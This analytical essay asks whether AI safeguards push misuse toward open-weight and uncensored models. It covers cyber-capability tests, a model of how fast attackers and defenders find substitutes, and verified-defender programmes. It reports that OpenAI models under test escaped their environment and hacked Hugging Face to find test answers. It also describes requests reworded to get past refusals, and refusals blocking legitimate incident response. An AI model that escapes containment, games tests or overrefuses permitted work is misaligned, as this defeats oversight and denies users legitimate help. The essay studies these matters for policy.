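The number of months is a poor guide to what a person can do with the weaker model. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the most capable closed models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

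The gap was narrower in a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. No one was defending the simulated network, so the results apply best to small organisations with poor security.

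In July, Kimi K3 was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted to take over a fully functioning browser, but it might have been good enough to attack a badly protected business. Such limits can disappear quickly. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers have a short time to work out what the fix repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed one click from the victim. Epoch AI estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

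The gap can also vary between hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but lower than both on a test of exploiting them.

For much other work, a model that is a few months behind is already good enough. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can, measured by how long the tasks take people. It finds that either kind will do for tasks that would take a person under eight hours. A fraudster who wants a few hundred convincing emails is unlikely to notice the difference.

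### Cheap to rent, expensive to run

Open-weight models usually cost less to use than closed models of similar ability. AISI calculated the cost of its tests from the developers' advertised prices, pairing each open-weight model with a closed one that performed similarly on the short tasks. The long attack used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for.

| Model | One long simulated attack | One short task that both models in the pair always solved |
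|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The $1.19 cost is less impressive given that DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months earlier.

More importantly for displacement, these prices are for using a model on its developer's servers, where Z.ai and DeepSeek can monitor requests and close accounts, just as Anthropic can. They may not do so thoroughly, but a person who switches to them for the low price hasn't escaped supervision altogether.

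To do that, they would have to run the model themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes even in the compact format Moonshot uses. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips and warns that the model barely fits. With the smaller B200 chips, it needs at least 16.

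A person can rent this hardware, much as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. The cloud company would know who was paying but normally wouldn't read the prompts. Renting is realistic for a criminal group with some money and technical skill, but much less so for someone who wants to harass an ex-partner.

Most people who want privacy therefore need a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. For somebody with an ordinary computer, the gap may be closer to a year than to the three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models. But many harmful tasks, including writing threats and simple scams, didn't need the best model even a year ago.

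### Whether the models comply

Some open-weight models do harmful work with their original safeguards in place, so people don't always need an uncensored model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, it refused most of them, even when the testers tried well-known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software without a stated bad purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint tests.

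The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models.

The safeguards seem to respond mainly to obvious bad intent, and a request for hacking help can be worded without showing any. A request for a blackmail letter or a racist tirade is harder to disguise as innocent, so an uncensored model makes more difference for those requests.

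*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that uncensored models complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one group, the original models answered 21 per cent of harmful requests and the altered versions answered 78 per cent.

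An ordinary computer can run a model that rarely refuses, but not one close to the best in ability. A person who leaves a hosted service for such a model gets fewer refusals and more privacy, but less capability. Whether the switch leads to more harm depends on whether refusals, lack of privacy or limited capability had been holding the person back.

### How many uncensored models there are

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary hardware. Three accounts had published 52 per cent of the copies.

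The people who make uncensored models are mostly not the people who repackage them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers, 61 per cent of whom had published only one model. The copies sit in different accounts and on different sites, so removing an original doesn't remove the model. The account that published the second-largest number of copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but other people's copies of the same models remain.

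Supply has been growing fast. Before November 2025, when a tool that automated much of the work appeared, makers published about 89 originals a month. Afterwards they published about 338. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Other counts are hard to compare with these. Sokhansanj identified 8,608 altered models, and Lin and colleagues identified 11,598. About three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' models were compressed copies, and their definition also includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1. People build on this general-purpose model for all kinds of projects, so its download count is almost useless as a measure of misuse.

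Downloads are also very uneven. Sokhansanj found that the most popular five per cent of publishers accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads. A total of several thousand models therefore greatly overstates the number that people choose between.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses or recommends an uncensored model, and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and hacking or security tools 16 per cent. An AI model classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for harmless or harmful purposes.

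Nobody checked these judgements by hand, and an earlier study by Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. For that study, two security professionals read through GitHub projects and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of these harmless and 14, or six per cent, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or stories with sexual or otherwise offensive content, and one imitated Hitler. The two studies covered different periods and used different definitions, so malicious applications haven't necessarily become four times as common.

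The number of applications also doesn't show how many people use them. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. One hacking chatbot had 201 stars, but many of the others may have had no users except their makers.

Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program with its own catalogue that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use models from one family, Dolphin. 10a Labs attributes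 this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's catalogue.

This supports the argument from small obstacles. People who publish software on GitHub generally know how to program, so they could have set up one of the thousands of models available on Hugging Face without much trouble. Yet many used whatever was easiest to install. If a few extra steps influence programmers this much, they should put off even more of the people who can't program and have only a passing interest in doing harm.

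The evidence still shows only a coincidence in time. AI coding tools also improved a great deal in 2025, which made any kind of software easier to publish. 10a Labs didn't compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models. Its data end about four months after the surge in uncensored models began, so they would not show a delayed effect on applications.

If ease of use drives growth, small obstacles deter some people, but the safeguards on hosted models weaken whenever open-weight models become easier to use. Some sellers have already removed the need to install anything. Venice.ai runs uncensored models on its own servers and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of them. 10a Labs also found 110 applications that mention the messaging app Telegram, where users can talk to a bot.

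### Did these users come from hosted services?

None of these counts measures displacement, because they don't show whether users had tried a hosted model first. The supply of uncensored models could have grown for other reasons, such as better tools and more models to alter. For instance, the share of uncensored models made from Chinese originals rose from one per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs thinks this happened because Chinese models had become widely available, not because the people altering models preferred them.

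Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models for coding, medical questions or hacking, and think developers made them because ordinary models often refuse requests on these subjects. Even if they are right, that doesn't show where the users came from. Sexual role-play was the most common service on the uncensored chat websites in the study, and many people who use these services may never have had a hosted model that allowed it.

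Many people also seem to use both kinds of model. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and 71 per cent of them also offered closed models or open-weight models with safeguards. On Muah.AI, an erotic role-play site with over 14,000 active users, more expensive subscriptions unlock more powerful models, including GPT-4. Some customers apparently pay extra for capability even on a site whose main attraction is fewer refusals.

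Criminal forums provide little evidence of a mass move to uncensored models. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found only 32 that mentioned such models by name, though this count would exclude sellers who hide which model they use. About 20 of the 32 advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to paid criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. At least some of the movement is therefore between unsafe tools and doesn't count as displacement from a hosted service with safeguards.

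Records of actual use would be better evidence than counts of models, but WYSU points out that developers can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Hosting companies do have usage figures. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Many customers clearly consider these models good enough, but the total doesn't separate misuse from ordinary business, and low prices could explain most of the volume.

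Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many companies' models, are better placed to see whether a customer resends a refused request to another model. A rise in open-weight models' overall share of requests would not show this, because people also switch to save money.

AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban have a different weakness, which is that a company can describe in detail what someone did before the ban but usually learns what they did next only by luck. OpenAI found out in the Takaichi campaign because the same user came back. Such cases prove that refusal doesn't always stop a determined user, but they can't show how often people switch to another model, because the company sees nothing more from those who give up or from those who switch and never return.

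Attacks that use open tools are also ambiguous evidence that refusals displace harm. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This would be displacement only if the attackers chose those agents after a hosted model refused to help, but they may have wanted privacy, lower costs or full control from the start.

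The clearest harm from open-weight models may involve images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the use of open-weight image models to make child abuse material. Offenders have strong reasons to keep every request private, and an image model needs far less computing power than Kimi K3. Many may therefore have started with open-weight models and never tried a hosted one. If so, stricter rules on hosted services would neither displace nor stop many of them.

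## Who is delayed: casual misusers, skilled attackers or defenders?

When a provider refuses a request, some people can easily use an open-weight model instead and others can't, so the refusal may delay one person by five minutes and another by a year. If the people delayed by a year are mostly criminals, the refusal has worked. If they are mostly the people who protect computer systems, it may have made those systems less safe, even if it also delayed some criminals.

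Commey built a mathematical model of this comparison, in which a developer must decide whether to keep an AI system hosted or release its weights. The system is useful for both attack and defence, and the decision affects three groups. Skilled attackers can pursue a substitute if the developer restricts the system. Casual misusers act only if access is easy. Defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems.

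### How fast each group finds a substitute

In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of finding one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Attackers with a rate of 2 would wait six months on average. About 39 per cent would have a substitute after three months, and 86 per cent after a year. The displacement ratio for this group would therefore keep rising after the restriction began, and a study that stopped at three months would miss more than half of those who eventually moved.

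Commey then calculates each group's expected time with a substitute, counting later years for less than earlier ones. The total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. This rises with λ, so under restriction attackers get more time with the capability than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. With Commey's starting values (0.95 for attackers, 0.70 for defenders and a discount rate of 0.35), attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. These are averages, and at the same rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

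A regulator may care more about a particular date. The capability that releasing the weights adds to a group by time t is

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the system is to that group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey works two examples for a date one year away:

| | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster: rate | 0.2 | 1.5 |
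| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Capability that release adds | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find substitutes faster: rate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 1 |
| Capability that release adds | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When defenders find substitutes faster, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders, because most defenders would have had something similar within the year anyway. When attackers find substitutes faster, release still adds slightly more to attackers, because the system in this example is five times as useful for attack as for defence. If it were equally useful for both, release would favour defenders by 0.61 to 0.14. The two gains would be equal if the system were about 4.5 times as useful for attack.

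Casual misusers hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero and release gives them almost the full value of q. People who favour release often argue that attackers will get the capability anyway. That may be true of skilled attackers, but it doesn't apply to casual misusers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason to worry about them in particular. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, but few do either, because the long training also teaches a moral code. Someone who gets the same advice from an AI model has had no such training. (Plenty of skilled hackers are criminals, so this probably works less well for computer security than for medicine.)

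In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey also finds that release becomes better than hosting once attackers' rate of finding substitutes exceeds ρθ / (1 − θ). Here θ is the net harm of release if attackers could never find a substitute, as a share of the harm they would do with the released system. With θ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would otherwise take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 1 or more, as it could be if casual misuse is severe, hosting is always better, however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

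In the extreme case, where a hostile state already has an equally good system, restricting this one takes nothing away from that state but may leave defenders with fewer tools. Restriction is then worthwhile only if the casual misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

In the model, each group searches for a substitute independently. But a developer that publishes a strong open-weight model gives attackers and defenders a possible substitute on the same day. The outcome then depends on how quickly each group can start using it, which Commey explores by adding a delay after release. At the starting values, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the weights sooner than skilled attackers do.

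### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give selected defenders the system first and release it to everybody later. The head start is useful only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish deploying it and τ (tau) is the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is

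μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose μ is 0.5, so defenders need two years on average, and λ is 4, so attackers need three months. With a one-year head start, the chance is 0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11 per cent.

A longer head start barely helps, because attackers will nearly always have found a substitute by the end of the year. Even with unlimited time, defenders have only a one in nine chance of finishing first. If they worked twice as fast, their chance would rise to 20 per cent within the same year. At Commey's starting values, where defenders need about five months and attackers a little over a year, defenders with a head start of 1.72 years finish first 72 per cent of the time.

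The formula describes one typical defender. It assumes that the fix works and that nobody who receives the system early leaks it, so the real chance would be lower. It also doesn't show how many vulnerable systems the selected defenders look after. A developer could give early access to a dozen large companies that all apply the fix in time while thousands of small hospitals remain exposed.

### When removable safeguards help

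Skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it may seem pointless to include any. Commey assumes that attackers do remove them, and compares a release that has safeguards with one that has almost none. If the two are otherwise equal, safeguards are worth including when

δm > βfd

The left side is the harm that safeguards prevent, where m is the yearly harm from casual misuse and δ (delta) is the share they deter. On the right, d is the defenders' capability, f is the share of it they lose to unhelpful refusals, and β (beta) is the harm that each unit of defence prevents.

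Commey's starting values put m at 0.62 and δ at 62 per cent, so safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year. The defenders' capability is 1.5, and safeguards cost them 13 per cent of it. If each unit of defence prevents one unit of harm, the loss is about 0.20, and the safeguards do more good than harm. If casual misuse were only half as common, the two sides would be almost equal. (The full condition also counts other benefits of a less restricted model, and losses that nobody can reverse.)

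The argument from small obstacles is about the left side of this inequality. Safeguards may deter many casual misusers, but that is a poor reason to keep them if they obstruct defenders too often. Refusals on hosted models involve the same trade-off, except that skilled attackers can't simply delete those safeguards.

### How much depends on the inputs

Commey chose all these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and says that existing evidence doesn't establish how fast attackers or defenders find substitutes. A criminal group may take much more or much less than four months to start using a model that is four months behind on a test.

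Commey therefore tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, permanent hosting in 18.3 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. The next table shows how often permanent hosting was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

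| Input | Hosting wins, lowest quarter | Hosting wins, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| How fast attackers find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Amount of casual misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses from hosting, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The amount of casual misuse made the most difference. If that is realistic, people debating whether skilled attackers can get around a restriction may be focusing on the wrong group. But the result also depends on the input ranges Commey chose. With narrower ranges, hosting won in only 7.7 per cent of combinations. With wider ones it won in 32.3 per cent, almost as often as safeguarded release, which won in 33.4 per cent. These percentages show that somebody who favours any of the four policies could find plausible-looking inputs to support it, not how likely each policy is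 to be best.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of safeguards hindering defenders comes from July 2026, after an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers. The agents then collected credentials, such as access keys, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

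The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted its own AI agents to work out from the log what had happened, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which activity was a decoy. It first tried leading hosted models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

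The company did not initially name the models that had refused, but on 27 July it published a technical timeline identifying them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to the timeline, they "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), so they may have done some of it.

The replacement was Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an uncensored version. CAISI had found that this model mainly refused requests that stated a malicious purpose, and an investigator's request usually has none.

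It is unclear how long the refusals delayed the response. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, says that changing models caused a delay. Hugging Face doesn't say how long it was, and reports that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Nobody has published a comparison of both kinds of model on the same log, so it remains possible that the hosted ones would have been faster or more accurate if they hadn't refused.

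Bianco makes a stronger point about other organisations. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the staff and equipment to switch models in the middle of an emergency, which a hospital or town council probably doesn't have. In Commey's terms, Hugging Face found substitutes far faster than most defenders would, so a refusal would probably delay most defenders for longer than it delayed Hugging Face.

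Hugging Face also found that the switch had a benefit unrelated to refusals, because the attack data and the credentials in the log never left its systems. It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know who the intruder was. It noted that the attacker had no usage policy to obey, while its own investigators were running into refusals. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, with their refusals reduced and its usual monitoring classifiers switched off. The models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The imbalance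 between attacker and defenders was real, but it didn't come from displacement, because no attacker had met a refusal and moved to a less restricted model.

### Other defenders who met refusals

Other legitimate users have had the same problem as Hugging Face. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026) describes a much smaller job. An engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements to a product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer used GLM 5.3 to prove that the flaw was real, fix it and check the fix.

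The engineer used GLM 5.3 through a company that hosts it in the European Union rather than running it at home. The work therefore moved from one hosting company to another, and some supervision may have remained.

Some defenders rephrase a refused request instead of switching to another AI service. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports an exercise at the security company ExtraHop, which asked AI agents to investigate whether somebody was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw. When the team described the same investigation as a server making connections it shouldn't, most models completed it, though one still refused. Attackers can reword requests too, so a refusal that is easy to avoid by rewording may delay both groups by only a few minutes.

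Security companies are also building products that can pass a request to another model when one refuses. According to TechTarget, 15 of them formed an alliance in July, which has proposed a common design for this. Such products would greatly shorten the delay for their customers. But the companies have other reasons to use several models. In tests by Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40 per cent of the flaws, and different models often found different ones. Growth in the use of multiple models is therefore weak evidence that refusals are driving customers away.

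### Are security researchers leaving American models?

In late July 2026, reports began to circulate that security researchers were abandoning American AI models because of their safeguards. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), published in France on 25 July under a headline saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are driving researchers away, seems to retell an English article. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* is a short notice that reproduces what appears to be the opening of that article and links to the rest. Both give the same account of vetted access programmes and the June export controls, including the remark that a report of a way around the safeguards was at least part of the reason for the controls. They probably draw on the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as two independent reports.

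The English title says that safeguards are impeding researchers, which is a weaker claim than the French headline. The interviews, as Begeek relays them, support the weaker one better:

| Researcher | What they told the reporter |
|---|---|
| Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat | Answers are inconsistent and limits change almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes. This pushes serious researchers to models such as GLM on their own computers. |
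| Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group | Exploiting a flaw can be a necessary step in proving that it needs fixing, so nobody can cleanly separate attack from defence. |
| Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher | Large private companies should not decide alone what is acceptable in security. |
| Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense | The vetted programmes are infantilising. His team uses leading models to analyse software, but local models to find flaws and write exploits, so that the flaws don't leak. |
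| Giuseppe Cali | He uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, not to find flaws. |
| An anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone parts | Outside Anthropic's programme, its tools become almost useless once they detect security work. |

Only Thompson describes researchers leaving because of refusals, and Begeek gives no number. Stagno's team uses local models for secrecy, and would probably keep using them even if hosted models never refused anything. It still uses leading models for other work. The interviews show that some experienced people are frustrated and that at least one team divides its work between hosted and local models, but six people are too few to show how common either is.

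These are also "offensive" researchers, who look for flaws that would let someone break into a system. Some do this so that the owner can repair the flaws, and others supply people who want to exploit them. When such a researcher switches to another model, it isn't obvious whether defenders have lost a tool or attackers have gained one. As Anley points out, both kinds of researcher may make the same request.

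### Programmes for verified defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic accept that their safeguards obstruct some legitimate work, and both run programmes that relax them for people they have checked. OpenAI announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), explaining that its restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". It expected many capable models to become widely available soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have its best models first. This is close to Commey's head start, except that the head start ends when a rival releases a model, not when OpenAI does.

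By April the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can examine a program for flaws without its source code. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves. It planned to rely instead on identity checks and other objective criteria, and to automate them increasingly.

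According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, people who haven't joined the programme can still use its public models to find flaws in their own code and patch known ones, but its classifiers may interrupt them when they analyse malware or test whether an exploit works. This may have happened to the engineer with the one-line fix, who wanted proof that the flaw was real. By October, Anthropic had divided the programme into three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, and need a paid plan. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for the highest tier.

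These programmes should reduce the delay for defenders who get in, but they can't help everyone and are sometimes too slow. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. If Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic on the first day, under the same target, the answer would have been due around 20 July. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own programme only after the attack.

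Verification also requires people to give up some privacy. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to detect misuse, and OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive models for customers who don't want their data kept. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, and some organisations that are already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for now. But a researcher like Stagno, who doesn't want to share an undisclosed flaw with outsiders, has little reason to join. The engineer who objected to sending a passport and waiting days for permission to protect a product has little reason to join either.

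Anthropic will turn down some applicants. It may reject an organisation because the organisation's main business isn't defence, because Anthropic can't confirm who it is, or because a government might force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each of these rules could keep out a dangerous user but will sometimes exclude a genuine defender, who may then use an open-weight model. The rules probably most affect small organisations and those in countries Anthropic considers risky, which may also have the fewest alternatives.

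Commey proposes an emergency route for cases like Hugging Face's. A provider could check critical organisations in advance, then unlock the relevant requests for a single incident. The work would take place in an isolated workspace, with records that nobody can secretly alter, and the provider would review it afterwards. This would cut the wait from days to perhaps minutes without relaxing the safeguards for everyone, though a criminal who stole an approved organisation's credentials could try to use the same route.

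### Would attackers switch as easily?

Hugging Face's move shows that a refusal can lead a capable user to switch to an open-weight model, and that the model can be good enough for demanding work. After the refusal, the team looked for a substitute and found one while under pressure. A criminal group with similar equipment could follow the same steps and might meet no stronger safeguards. After this case, it is hard to argue that refusals by a few American companies put such a task out of reach for every skilled attacker.

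But Hugging Face needed a model to read thousands of records and explain them, which is a different task from breaking into a well-defended system. A model good enough for an investigation may fail at an attack, as Kimi K3 did when AISI and CAISI asked it to take over a browser. Some attackers who leave a hosted model would therefore lose more capability than Hugging Face did.

Attackers and defenders also have different reasons to use or avoid hosted models. Hugging Face had nothing to hide from the police and tried hosted models first. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models because the developers' security teams would monitor and block them. If so, refusals would cause few skilled attackers to switch models and would mostly delay defenders. Saxe therefore wants the strongest hacking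 capabilities to be widely available in closed models, with monitoring to catch abuse.

However, Saxe offers no figures, and the user behind the Takaichi campaign twice went to ChatGPT for help with a covert operation. Bianco, by contrast, writes that state-sponsored hackers started on companies' models and simply moved to self-hosted ones after the companies banned them. That would be clear displacement, but Bianco doesn't name a group or say how many moved.

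The Hugging Face case is even less informative about casual misusers. They rarely have the company's equipment or expertise, so its success shows little about whether they would find an uncensored chatbot or give up.

People with legitimate purposes can also talk openly about switching models. Hugging Face published its experience to help other defenders, and the engineer wrote a blog post to complain. A criminal who switches models has good reason to keep quiet about it, so most publicly known cases would be legitimate even if malicious ones were far more common.

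## What measurements would show displacement from an AI service?

Nobody seems to have done a study that counts the people who switch models quietly as well as those who write about it. Such a study would examine one restriction on one class of outputs, introduced on a known date. Suppose a developer stops its chatbot from undressing people in photographs but leaves its API unchanged. Researchers would look for the missing requests on the API, at rival companies and on uncensored models, and check whether fewer people became victims.

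Real restrictions are rarely so simple. X limited Grok's image editing twice in under a week, so weekly figures couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. An older case may be more useful. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Stability AI left sexual images out of the training data for an image generator it released in November 2022, then apparently restored them in a July 2023 version after a backlash. If the omission sent people back to older versions, downloads of those versions should have risen after November 2022 and fallen after July 2023. Few unrelated events would produce both the rise and the fall, although each new version also differed in other ways.

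### Who holds the figures

| What to count each week | Who has the figures | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to undress people, on the chatbot and the API | The developer | Published summaries and a few research programmes |
| The same requests at rival companies | Each rival, and marketplaces such as OpenRouter | Broad topics only |
| Downloads of uncensored models | Hugging Face and similar sites | Recent totals for each model |
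| Requests to hosted uncensored models | Companies such as Venice.ai | Apparently nothing regular |
| Requests on personal computers | Nobody | Only what volunteers share |
| Reports from victims | Police, helplines and social networks | Whatever totals they publish |

Access to the developers' own figures has improved a little. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, complained that AI companies gave researchers no way to find out which feared harms were occurring. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes three outside institutions that have since designed and run their own studies of how people use Claude, without seeing raw conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but could not block inconvenient findings. A similar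 arrangement could supply the data for the first row of the table, but only for one company.

European law may give researchers access to some of ChatGPT's data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which obliges OpenAI to share data with researchers. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of November. But *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which is only part of its use. A request to edit a photograph probably isn't covered.

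*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's records of billions of requests to rival companies' models. The records include the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not the text. Software assigned topics to about 0.25 per cent of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with something to hide are unlikely to agree. The topics are also too broad, since "roleplay" includes both adult material and ordinary games. To measure displacement, OpenRouter would have to label requests for the suppressed material separately and record whether the same account tried another model after a refusal.

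Download counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anyone can crawl Hugging Face's public listings, as *Learning From the Best* (2026) did for 2.67 million models. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), each model's public count covers the past 30 days, and the study used Hugging Face's internal logs to get a weekly history. Two public counts taken a week apart share 23 days, so the difference between them is the newest week's downloads minus those from the week 30 days earlier. A rise might only mean that the earlier week was unusually quiet. The internal logs would solve this, but the study left out models that were no longer public when it collected the data, and people often delete uncensored ones.

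Download counts also don't show how many people downloaded a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, even one that only checks whether the file exists. It counts every file in GGUF, a format often used for compressed models, so copying a whole collection adds several downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that publishers on an expensive plan can get logs with each downloader's country and a scrambled identifier, but only for their own models. A full study would need these logs for the thousands of uncensored models that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found. Hugging Face could provide the logs, but the models' many separate publishers probably won't.

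Victim reports come closest to measuring the harm itself. However, a restriction often follows a scandal, and publicity encourages victims to come forward, so reports could rise while abuse falls. Researchers should record when the abuse happened as well as when the victim reported it.

### The equation and its comparison class

The comparison class should be requests the developer did not suppress, such as those to remove strangers from holiday photographs. A price change or a better image model would probably affect both classes. Requests to put someone in tighter clothes would be a bad choice, because people who can't get nude images may ask for those instead. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, advise researchers to exclude any comparison series that the intervention could affect indirectly, and give the example of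 doctors who replace a restricted drug with a similar one.

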